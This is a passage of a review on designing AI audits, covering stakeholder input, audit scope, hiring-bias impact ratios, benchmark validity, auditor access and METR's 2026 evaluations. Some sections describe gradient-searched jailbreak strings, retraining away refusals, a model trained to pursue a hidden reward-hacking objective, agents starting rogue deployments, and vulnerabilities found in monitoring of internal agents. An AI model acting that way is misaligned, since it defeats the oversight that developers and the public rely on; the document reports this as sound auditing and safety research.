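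But participants often judged a disparity by whether it seemed realistic, even though the instructions explained that AI characters had made the choices. In one scenario, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this portrayed women as overly fearful, while another thought it was realistic. A crowd may therefore dismiss the stereotypes it finds most familiar. It seems safer to let a crowd add cases to an auditor's list than to let it remove them.

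AI assistance can make user-led audits more productive, but it can also reduce what users themselves contribute. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 71 people tried to make a shopping chatbot misbehave, both with and without AI agents that suggested prompts, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. With the agents' help, the average success rate of their attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individuals explored a wider range of attacks. However, the suggestions steered what people tried next, and participants often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with little change.

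The higher success rate is good evidence that the help uncovers more failures. It is less clear how much human judgement remains in the reports. An auditor could ask users to record their own verdict before seeing the AI's, which would show how often the AI changes their minds. The four industry practitioners the team interviewed wanted to know what the audit had covered, whether an attack still worked after a fix, and how well the auditing agents performed.

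### Letting the auditee correct the facts

An audited company usually knows its own system best and has a strong motive to find mistakes in a critical report. The auditor can therefore send it a draft with the supporting evidence and a deadline for replying. The company replies with alleged errors and proof, and the auditor decides what to change. A journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the journalist's own organisation gives each target the method, data and code, because correcting any mistake the company finds makes the published findings stronger.

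Suppose the draft finds that a developer ran a safety test a week after releasing a model. If the developer proves that the date in the log is when someone uploaded the file, not when the test ran, the auditor should correct the finding. If the developer calls the delay unimportant, the auditor can print that opinion as a response. If the developer has since changed its process, the auditor can add that but shouldn't delete the finding. Manheim and colleagues insist on this last point. They note that financial auditors report material misstatements rather than just having the company amend them, and they want AI auditors to report safety failures even when the developer fixed them before release.

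This check catches only errors that count against the company, because a company has no reason to point out errors in its favour. Too much cooperation can also compromise the auditor. Outside researchers audited the hiring company pymetrics and published their results in a peer-reviewed paper, but the company had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors. Many academics signed an open letter criticising the company for marketing the work as a third-party audit. Publishing a company's comments next to the auditor's responses would at least let readers judge the company's influence, though the company may also seek redactions, which are different from factual corrections.

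### Consultation that changes nothing

Organisations can consult people without acting on what they say. An internal auditor at a social media company told Costanza-Chock and colleagues about design workshops full of sticky notes and said, "I've never seen any of that translate into model and into code". Practitioners who spoke to Ojewale and colleagues worried about "participation washing", in which an organisation uses the appearance of involvement to gain legitimacy, and stressed that participants should be paid fairly.

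One reply is to keep a log of which input changed which decision. These entries are for an imaginary audit of a hiring tool:

| Input | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blind applicants report that the tool scores eye contact | Add tests with applicants who don't face the camera | The draft had no such test |
| An experienced auditor says the planned interviews would take two months | Interview fewer people and survey the rest | The budget covers three weeks |
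| The company asks to exclude an older version | Keep it in the audit | Employers still use it |

The log has to include rejected suggestions, since otherwise nobody can tell whose objections the designers usually accept. Designers could still pad it with trivial changes, and a change may make the audit worse. But they would find it hard to justify recording no changes after 20 interviews.

Stakeholders also have little influence if they are consulted after designers have chosen the tools. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study of workshops with educators in Hawai'i, reports that many participants wanted to audit a system's sources, and that general-purpose tools didn't always meet their needs. It recommends letting communities shape the tools as well as run the tests. Mökander and colleagues also sought early input, publishing their blueprint partly to provoke reactions from stakeholders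 before policymakers had settled the rules.

Manheim and colleagues argue that even a good consultation isn't enough if it happens only once. Models, their uses and their effects on society keep changing, so the concerns people raise this year may not be the ones that matter next year. They say a safety standard written for ChatGPT at its launch would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023. They propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit standards with developers, auditors, regulators and the public, including people whom AI systems have harmed. They model it on the bodies that oversee standards in accounting, aviation, nuclear power and medicine.

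The argument for continuing engagement is convincing, but the argument for this particular board is weaker because it rests on analogy. The same paper warns that companies have captured regulation in other industries. A permanent process may make capture easier, because a large developer can send staff to every meeting and a rejected job applicant can't. The proposal leaves the board's funding and governance to a coalition that would include the developers, and it concedes that a board wouldn't solve capture by itself. Paying public members and publishing a decision log would help, but neither would stop companies from threatening to withdraw.

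### Agreement is not a test

As with the seven claims and the eight principles, agreement among reviews, interviewees and workshops is weak evidence if they could all be making the same mistake.

Suppose 16 experts estimate a detection rate, and each expert's error has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 20/√16 = 5 points. In general, the standard deviation of the average is s × √(r + (1 − r)/n), where s is the standard deviation for one expert, n is the number of experts and r is the correlation between any two experts' errors. If r is 0.5, it is 14.6 points for 16 experts and 14.2 for 100. Adding to the original 16 one equally fallible expert whose errors are independent of theirs, and weighting the estimates optimally, would reduce it to about 12. A designer who has already consulted a dozen AI auditors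 would therefore probably gain more from a food inspector than from another AI auditor, because the inspector is less likely to share their errors.

Shared materials can produce the same problem. In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) report on a 90-minute workshop in which 16 queer people with technical backgrounds examined four scenarios, including a mental health chatbot for queer youth and a content moderation system. Each group of four examined a different scenario, and all four groups traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. But every group had used a worksheet with questions about those stages, such as "Who decided this problem needs solving?" The organisers acknowledge that the worksheets may explain the agreement.

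The workshop produced specific concerns that an auditor could investigate, such as whether therapy transcripts in the training data treat queer identities as illnesses. It couldn't show that a conventional audit would have missed them, because nobody ran one for comparison. The shopping chatbot experiment is stronger evidence on this point, since the same people worked under both conditions and the results could have shown that the help made no difference. A modest version of that comparison for the workshop would give the same scenarios to technical auditors and to queer participants without worksheets, then have reviewers judge the harms without knowing which group wrote which list.

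## Choosing what to examine and against which standard

Reviews and workshops usually produce more concerns than one audit can cover, so the designer has to choose which parts of a company and its technology to examine. The designer then has to state each concern precisely enough that an auditor can tell whether the company has dealt with it. Even a careful audit can fail if the auditor examines the wrong parts or doesn't know what would count as a problem.

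### Auditing the developer, the model and its applications

Mökander and colleagues propose governance audits of the company that develops a language model, model audits of the model before anyone builds products on it, and application audits of those products.

In a governance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer's risk management could catch the problems that language models cause. The auditor also makes sure there is a dated record of the model's intended uses, training data, design choices and tests, and maps who is responsible for what. This audit requires the most access of the three, covering staff, facilities, documents and information about how and why the company built the model. The main output is a full report to the developer's directors and managers, who usually keep it private. Regulators and companies that build on the model may receive selected parts.

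In a model audit, the auditor tests the trained model and reviews its training data. The auditor needs to be able to change the model's parameters and see what its developer trained it to do, but doesn't need access to the rest of the company. The auditor then reports the model's abilities and limitations. The developer can use the report to retrain the model or restrict its licence, and other companies can use it to decide what to build.

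An application audit has two parts. The auditor first checks whether the product's purpose is legal and falls within the uses that the model's developer allows. The auditor then examines how the product affects people and the environment, regardless of its purpose, using trials before release and monitoring afterwards. Mökander and colleagues think that public documents and the ability to send inputs and read outputs are typically enough for this. That seems too little for some products. For example, an auditor needs the employer's records to find out whom a hiring tool rejected. The audit produces findings that the public can read, at least in summary, and logs of what the product did.

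Each audit should make the others easier. Suppose a firm builds a hiring assistant on a language model. The governance auditor records that the developer's licence forbids rejecting applicants without human review, and the model auditor finds that the model misreads CVs by people writing in a second language. The application auditor then knows to check whether a person reviews every rejection and whether the firm has done anything about the misread CVs. After release, the logs show that reviewers almost never overturn a rejection. The developer can use this finding to revise the model and its documentation, and the next governance auditor checks that the developer has a process for making such revisions.

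This only works if the results reach the next auditor. The three audits require different skills, so different organisations may carry them out, and the governance report is usually private. A designer therefore has to decide in advance which findings each auditor will pass on, and to whom.

### Choosing which properties of a model to test

A model has far more properties than an auditor can test. Mökander and colleagues recommend testing those that are socially and ethically relevant, predictably transferable and possible to measure. A property is relevant if it is directly linked to a risk, and transferable if it affects the products built on the model.

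The tendency to leak training data does well on all three tests. The leaked data may include names and social security numbers, a product can inherit the weakness from its model, and auditors can measure how far a model has memorised rare sequences from its training data. Truthfulness is a harder case. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions from 38 areas, gives a percentage score, but Mökander and colleagues warn that a model with a high score may still be untruthful in a specialised field. A hospital would therefore learn little from the score about the model's medical advice. Unjust discrimination depends on the setting, so Mökander and colleagues leave most of its assessment to application audits.

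Requiring that a property be measurable keeps auditors from reporting meaningless numbers, but it also steers them towards risks that already have a test. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks with a scoring method) and found that 81% tested only for risks that people had already defined. If a serious risk has no usable test, the designer can assign it to a governance audit or list it as unexamined. Omitting it without comment would make the audit look more complete than it is.

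### Examining the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, mainly to avoid what they call an abstraction error. An auditor makes this error when they judge the company's overall risk from only one part of it and reach a wrong conclusion.

An audit can miss serious risks if it examines the wrong system or only part of the right one. An auditor may examine the best-known chatbot while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company. The tested version may have different filters or tools from the one customers use. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but help with it once other software lets the model use tools and work through a long task. A company may also protect its public service well but store the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, less securely. A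 thief who copied the weights could run the model without the public service's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

Internal use of models is probably the best argument for the wider scope, since internal tools may have broader permissions than the public product. An application audit of a customer's product won't cover internal use, and a model audit won't show what the company lets the model do. A governance audit could cover this, and Mökander and colleagues want governance auditors to look at high-risk projects that developers would rather not discuss publicly. Brundage and colleagues explicitly include internal use in the audit.

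Governance and computing hardware are worth auditing as well as models and systems. Hardware can reveal activities that the company hasn't mentioned. Suppose a developer used 100 units of computing power last year, and its known models and customers account for 70. It may have used the other 30 for harmless experiments or for a large model that nobody told the auditor about. If the company can't explain the difference, either it doesn't fully know what its computing power was used for or it is hiding something.

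An auditor with three weeks who tries to cover a whole company may examine nothing properly. Brundage and colleagues allow individual audits to focus on one part, as long as the auditor relates the conclusion to the rest of the company. A quick way to do this is to start with an inventory of every model in use, including internal ones, with its users and permissions. The auditor can then choose a few for close examination and name the others in the report. The company could leave a model off the list, but the hardware records offer a partial check.

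### Turning a vague aim into a criterion

An auditor can't check whether a hiring tool is "unbiased" until somebody decides what that means. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider judges whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other standard. The auditor uses published criteria, and the system must satisfy all of them to comply. The auditor must be able to verify each criterion with evidence obtainable during the audit. The paper's authors all work for BABL AI, which carries out such audits, so they have practical experience but also a commercial interest.

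In a typical criterion audit, the auditor learns how the system works and the company submits documents for each criterion. The auditor then tests whether the documents are accurate, for example by watching staff rerun a calculation. The published report shows whether the company met each criterion and gives the auditor's overall opinion.

The framework's worked example is New York City's Local Law 144. The law forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public. The authors turned this into 14 criteria. Eight concern the statistical analysis, and they make the company commit itself on points that "unbiased" leaves open:

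- which tool it is analysing, if several work together
- which applicants are in the data, and how it learned their race and sex
- which outcome counts as success for an applicant
- which groups it compares, and how many applicants it couldn't assign to a group

The other six go beyond what the law explicitly requires. Three cover whether somebody at the company is accountable for bias and can influence changes to the product. The remaining three cover whether the company has assessed the risks of bias, including from the perspective of the people affected. The authors added these because they think statistics alone can't show how a tool causes harm.

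They give an example of how the parts help each other. A company notes in its risk assessment that recruiters are much more likely to contact candidates on the first page of results. The auditor who reads this should tell the colleague checking the statistics, because a tool could "select" candidates from two groups equally often and still put one group on page two.

### The impact ratio

The central number in a Local Law 144 audit is the impact ratio. The rule that the city's consumer and worker protection department, DCWP (2023), adopted tells auditors to calculate each group's selection rate and compare it with that of the most selected group. In symbols:

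impact ratio = (group's selection rate) / (highest selection rate of any group)

If a tool selects 30 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in another, the selection rates are 0.3 and 0.5, and the first group's ratio is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Under the criterion audit, the company has to explain any ratio below 0.8, the figure in a federal guideline called the four-fifths rule. The first group would have needed 40 selections to reach 0.8.

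The result depends heavily on what counts as selection. Suppose the 30 and 50 applicants got interviews, and the employer then hired 9 from the first group and 10 from the second. The hiring rates are 9% and 10%, so the ratio is 0.9. Whether the employer has a ratio that needs explaining therefore depends on whether selection means getting an interview or being hired. This is why the framework requires the company to justify its choice of outcome and the auditor to judge that justification.

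Comparing only selection rates can also hide differences in rejection rates. If a tool selects 96% of one group and 98% of another, the ratio of selection rates is about 0.98, but the tool rejects members of the first group twice as often.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chose the right people. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), a paper on complying with the law, presents the city's choice of measure as understandable, since an auditor can calculate it without knowing who would have done the job well. But suppose a tool picks the best 40 applicants from one group and 40 at random from another group of the same size. The ratio is 1, even though the tool has treated good applicants in the second group badly. A low ratio isn't proof of discrimination either, because more applicants in one group may lack a licence that the job requires.

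When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) object in *Local Law 144* that this misses differences elsewhere in the distribution. For example, if half of each group scores above the median, the ratio of these shares is 1, even if the 20 highest scores all belong to one group. An employer that interviews only the top 20 would then interview nobody from the other group.

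The ratio may also leave people out. It is required only for race or ethnicity and sex, so it won't reveal discrimination by age or disability. The auditor may exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which could mean 99 people out of 5,000. Sampling error makes ratios for small groups unreliable, but excluding a group doesn't show that the tool is fair to it. The criterion audit still requires a justification for the exclusion, along with the group's size and selection rate.

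*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules don't settle whether the audit covers the hiring tool alone or the whole decision process around it. An auditor who examines only the tool could miss recruiters who never open the second page of results.

Finally, Local Law 144 doesn't require a tool to reach a minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 can comply by having the audit done, publishing a summary and giving the required notices. The ratio is still useful as a warning that a tool needs a closer look, but it is a poor definition of fairness.

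### Does the test measure safe behaviour?

Tests of language models are often less closely linked to the property of interest than the impact ratio is to fair hiring. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. It describes a benchmark as a task and a scoring method that together stand in for something a researcher wants to measure. A benchmark can lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to, because the researcher never defined the target, chose an unsuitable task or scored it badly. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity.

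"Safe behaviour" is an example of a contested idea. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compared five safety benchmarks that all took their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of requests and a scorer, which is a language model with instructions for judging the responses. All five scorers judged every response collected from 13 open-source models.

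The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer rated about 97% of the models' responses to its requests unsafe. Four other scorers rated about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same responses unsafe. The harshest scorer counted almost anything that resembled an answer as unsafe, while the most lenient counted only responses with specific harmful details. If a model refuses to help steal personal data but then explains how data breaches happen, the scorers may well rate the response differently. An audit criterion of "no more than 20% unsafe responses" would have passed these models as a group under the most lenient scorer and failed them under the other four.

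Comparing models with each other avoids some of this problem, because a harsh scorer lowers the scores of all of them. The safest and least safe models kept similar ranks whichever benchmark the researchers used. The ranks of models in the middle varied much more, and one model trained for finance varied by nine places out of 13.

Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the kind of harm. The average correlation between their rankings of models was 0.84 for fraud and 0.29 for privacy, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. A model's privacy rank on one benchmark predicted its ranks in that benchmark's other categories better than it predicted its privacy rank on a different benchmark. The researchers matched categories by their labels, so "privacy" may have covered quite different requests on different benchmarks. An auditor who picks a benchmark by its label faces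 the same problem.

Sometimes a test mostly measures a different property from the one it is meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. One of these, BBQ, tests for social bias with questions about ambiguous situations. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so the model should say so. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. The models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. A developer might therefore raise a model's BBQ score by improving its reasoning, without making it less biased. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when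 they release a model.

If two safety tests agree only weakly, an auditor can't use either one as evidence about safety in general. Both tests may still be good, because, as Desai and colleagues point out, safety may have several parts, and good tests of different parts needn't agree.

Even a good measure of a model's responses does not directly measure harm. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the 210 safety benchmarks they examined used isolated, single-turn exchanges, though real users can keep asking. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, without which a pass rate counts an insult the same as usable instructions for a weapon.

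Even without a better benchmark, auditors can write down what counts as unsafe before testing, with borderline examples, and apply at least two scorers to the same responses. People can then read the responses on which the scorers disagree. Khan and Hadfield-Menell similarly advise auditors to inspect these cases and the evidence that a scorer works, instead of relying on the total score. Two scorers can share a mistake, but their disagreements show where the definition is unclear. Auditors can also limit their claims to what a test can support, such as "the model gave no usable instructions in reply to 300 single-message requests about fraud" instead of "the model is safe".

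### Compliance audits and open-ended audits

Local Law 144 shows why compliance audits appeal to regulators. Two auditors with the same data and definitions should calculate the same impact ratio, and a reader can compare it with last year's figure or with another tool's. The rest of the audit is less repeatable than it looks, because the criteria repeatedly require auditors to judge whether the company's justification for a choice is "appropriate", and competent auditors could disagree. A designer can reduce the disagreement by publishing examples of acceptable and unacceptable justifications.

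The narrowness of compliance audits is harder to fix. A criterion audit depends on the law behind it, and its developers warn that overly restrictive requirements can turn it into a checklist exercise. They complain that the city's rule specifies in detail how to disclose impact ratios but doesn't require anyone to reduce bias. An auditor who followed only the rule could complete the audit correctly without asking how recruiters use the results.

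In an open-ended risk audit, the auditor might first ask whether small weaknesses could combine into a serious one. Brundage and colleagues note that penetration testers already combine weaknesses that a checklist would treat separately. An auditor of a hiring tool might notice that the default settings push part-time workers slightly down the list and that recruiters rarely look past the first page. Neither fact seems serious alone, but together they could shut out most part-time workers.

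The results of risk audits are hard to compare. If one auditor finds nine problems at one company and another finds three at a second company, the second company may be safer, or its auditor may have been less skilled or had less time. When an audit finds nothing, outsiders can't easily tell whether there were no problems or the auditor missed them. Companies can also dispute a finding more easily when no rule defines the problem.

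The better choice depends on how people will use the result. A regulator overseeing thousands of employers needs comparable figures, while a developer about to give a new model access to its internal systems would learn little from criteria written for older models. Mökander and colleagues use mainly open-ended questions for developers and models, and compliance checks for applications, where sector-specific laws often already exist. This is a reasonable starting point, but the hiring examples show that applications need some open-ended questions too.

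A designer with three weeks could spend two on the fixed criteria and keep the third for following leads. Discoveries from the third week can become new criteria. For instance, once an auditor has found the problem with the second page, the next edition could require an impact ratio for the applicants whom recruiters contacted. The fixed part would gradually broaden while staying comparable between companies, though it would always lag behind the open-ended work.

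## What evidence the auditor is allowed to see

Suppose an auditor has three weeks to check whether a developer tested every new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The auditor could spend all three weeks questioning the model without learning when the tests took place. Those dates are in the company's records, and the company decides who can read them. Audit designers therefore need to identify the evidence required to check each claim and request it before the audit begins.

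### What each kind of access can support

This table applies six kinds of access to the weapons-testing example.

| What the auditor can examine | A claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | The developer has promised to test every model before release | Whether it kept the promise |
| Queries to the system | This version gave usable instructions in reply to a particular prompt | How it would reply to prompts the auditor didn't try |
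| Model internals | The model has dangerous knowledge that its refusals conceal | Who could get past the refusals in practice |
| Training records | The training data included detailed papers on pathogens | What the model learned from them |
| Internal documents | Staff ran one of the six tests after the release | Whether other records tell a different story |
| Staff | A manager knew the test was late and released the model anyway | Whether colleagues remember it the same way |

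An auditor with access from a lower row doesn't automatically have the access in the rows above it. For example, an auditor who reads internal documents and interviews staff may never get to query the model. Auditors can also use one kind of access to check another. They can ask an engineer why a log has two dates, and use the log to catch mistakes in the engineer's memory.

Auditors with the same kind of access can see different amounts of evidence. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1, it had ten business days of access through an API, an interface that lets software send inputs to a model and collect the outputs. It could also read the model's reasoning. An evaluator who sees only answers might conclude that a model solved a problem when its reasoning would show that it exploited a flaw in the test.

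### The case against relying on queries

Outside auditors' most common kind of access is querying the model, which shows them only what goes in and what comes out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this "black-box" access and argues that it can't support a rigorous audit by itself. With "white-box" access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and internal calculations, and can retrain it. "Grey-box" access falls in between. For example, the auditor might see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the company built and uses the system, such as its code, training data and internal test results.

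They argue that an auditor who can only send queries has to guess which inputs will cause trouble. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether any string of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), added to a dangerous request, would make the model comply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴ possible strings. An auditor with white-box access can calculate the gradient, which shows how small changes to the model's internal representation of each token would affect its probability of complying, and then try the most promising replacements first.

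White-box access also lets the auditor retrain the model to stop refusing. If the model then gives expert instructions that weren't in the retraining examples, it probably already had the knowledge. A developer that keeps its weights secure may not worry much about this, but anyone who stole them could retrain the model the same way.

An auditor who can only query a system also has trouble telling its parts apart. If a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter. The difference matters if staff inside the company use the model without the filter.

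Companies have good reasons to be careful with their weights. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole an API key for public models and later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an auditor holding copies of frontier models would be a much more valuable target. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run white-box methods through an interface that doesn't reveal the weights, or work at the developer's premises, either of which seems much safer than sending the weights out.

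The argument for white-box access is convincing for audits meant to rule out hidden capabilities, but it doesn't show that every auditor needs that access. To calculate an impact ratio for a hiring tool, for example, the auditor needs to know which applicants the tool selected, and seeing the tool's weights wouldn't help.

### Searching for a planted objective

In a real audit, nobody knows what the auditor missed, so it is hard to measure how much extra access helps. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by planting a hidden objective in a model for auditors to find.

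The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about errors in reward models, which are systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the language model to exploit some of these errors. It went on to exploit others that were only described in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly.

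Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking the model into odd behaviour, and using interpretability tools, which try to identify what a model's internal calculations represent.

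This result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it is weak evidence alone. If one of the four teams was bound to fail whatever access it had, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the team with only queries. That team may also have been less skilled than the others. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. The training data was probably unusually helpful, since it contained documents describing the errors the model exploited. A real developer's data may contain no such documents.

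*AuditBench* (2026), a larger follow-up, had more mixed results. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only queried the model, especially those that used another model to generate varied prompts. The agent also found behaviours more easily when the researchers had trained them into the models using invented documents rather than demonstrations. That difference supports the suspicion that the earlier experiment was easier than a real audit.

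In *AuditBench*, some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the agent failed to use it. Human experts might have done better, so the paper doesn't show that internal access is useless. It does suggest that a designer shouldn't spend most of a negotiation on getting the weights unless the audit team has people who know how to use them. A useful next experiment would randomly assign several teams to get query access alone, weights, training records, or both weights and records.

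### METR's 2026 engagements

METR worked with several of these kinds of access in 2026. Its engagements covered different questions about different models, so they are not a controlled comparison, but they show what an evaluator could say in each case.

On 20 October, METR published a review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's August risk report. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. A review like this can establish more or less depending on what the reviewer is allowed to see. A reviewer who sees only the company's report can check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but has to take the evidence itself on trust.

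An auditor can still find serious flaws in a company's case by checking its reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic hadn't accounted for the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. A careful reader could raise objections like these without access to the model.

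Much of the evidence that February report relied on was private. Anthropic had shared some of it with METR through other projects, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says METR didn't assess whether leaving this evidence out of the report was appropriate. Readers therefore shouldn't assume that an auditor who has seen private evidence agrees that it should stay private. Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for an earlier assessment, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Supplying both is better because the reviewer can compare them and see what the public is missing.

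#### Testing through an API

METR's evaluations of the Claude Mythos models show how an outside tester can run out of hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that none of the public models METR had evaluated had solved. METR couldn't set an upper bound and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

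By September, when METR evaluated Mythos 5.1, it was relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR supplemented this with its own tests. That was probably sensible given the time available, but it changed what conclusions the evaluation could support, because an evaluator who gets most of the evidence from the company is partly checking whether the company's account is coherent.

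The evaluation of Mythos 5.2 used a similar mixture. METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers. It was uncertain, but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development. The main evidence was the model's performance on a constrained version of an AI research competition, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a researcher. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR did the work without payment. The summary doesn't describe any redactions or show which sentences Anthropic edited.

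These evaluations appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish to describe new models, and readers can easily overestimate what they cover. METR (2026) explained that, in evaluating Claude Opus 5.5, it did not try to verify whether Anthropic was complying with the thresholds in its policies or to assess the model's alignment. A customer who knew only that "METR evaluated the model" might well believe that METR had done both.

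#### The pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing.

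METR assessed whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start rogue deployments. Testers can get evidence about means by querying a model and seeing whether it completes the necessary tasks. Opportunity depends on the company's monitoring and security, which an outsider can't observe by querying the model. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them.

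The companies could not veto the public report, but any private information in it needed their approval, and they could redact or anonymise what they had shared. METR promised to mention redactions explicitly only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It reported no such redactions beyond those noted in the text, but said that companies had removed some interesting supporting details.

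Any company could also have left without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR disclosed this, and it may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part. But silent exits can bias the published results. Suppose that 50 of 200 companies have a serious problem, and that half of those 50 leave before publication while all the others stay. The published reports would then cover 175 companies, 25 of which have a serious problem. Readers would see a rate of about 14% when the true rate was 25%. Publishing the number of companies that began the process would reveal that some had left, even without naming them.

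#### The November assessment

The most extensive of these engagements ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. The AI news site Bot Mutiny reports, in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees. METR also reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcount, and how employees used AI.

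METR describes this as a "high-access" assessment, which is weaker than full access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models as part of the assessment. The employee-like access that Anthropic announced on 15 October began only near the end of the assessment, so the assessment is not a good test of what evaluators could do if they had that access from the start.

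Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Alongside the assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

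METR examined the same model snapshot in its Mythos 5.2 evaluation and in the November assessment, where it is named "Model 3 Early", but had different access in each. With the API and Anthropic's answers, METR could estimate what that model was able to do. With internal records covering a series of models, it could estimate how quickly the company was improving them, which it could not have done by testing one snapshot.

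Records of unreleased models seem to have made a real difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone looking only at public models could explain the recent jump as a single step, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. The internal models make that explanation much less plausible, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz also says that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. If so, they probably changed their minds because of something new they saw in these records.

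### Putting evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down. He also proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, partly because a slowdown would be visible in internal models, computing use and staff plans long before it showed in released products. An evaluator who saw only released products would learn too late that a company had broken its promise to slow down.

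Anthropic has begun to put the idea into practice by giving six METR employees company equipment and workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It wants evaluators who have expertise in testing frontier models and hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

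Short placements have already produced findings. METR reported in March that one of its employees had found several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. In October it reported the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. An outsider with a customer account couldn't have done either exercise. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. A designer planning a similar placement should arrange for the evaluator to return and test the fixes.

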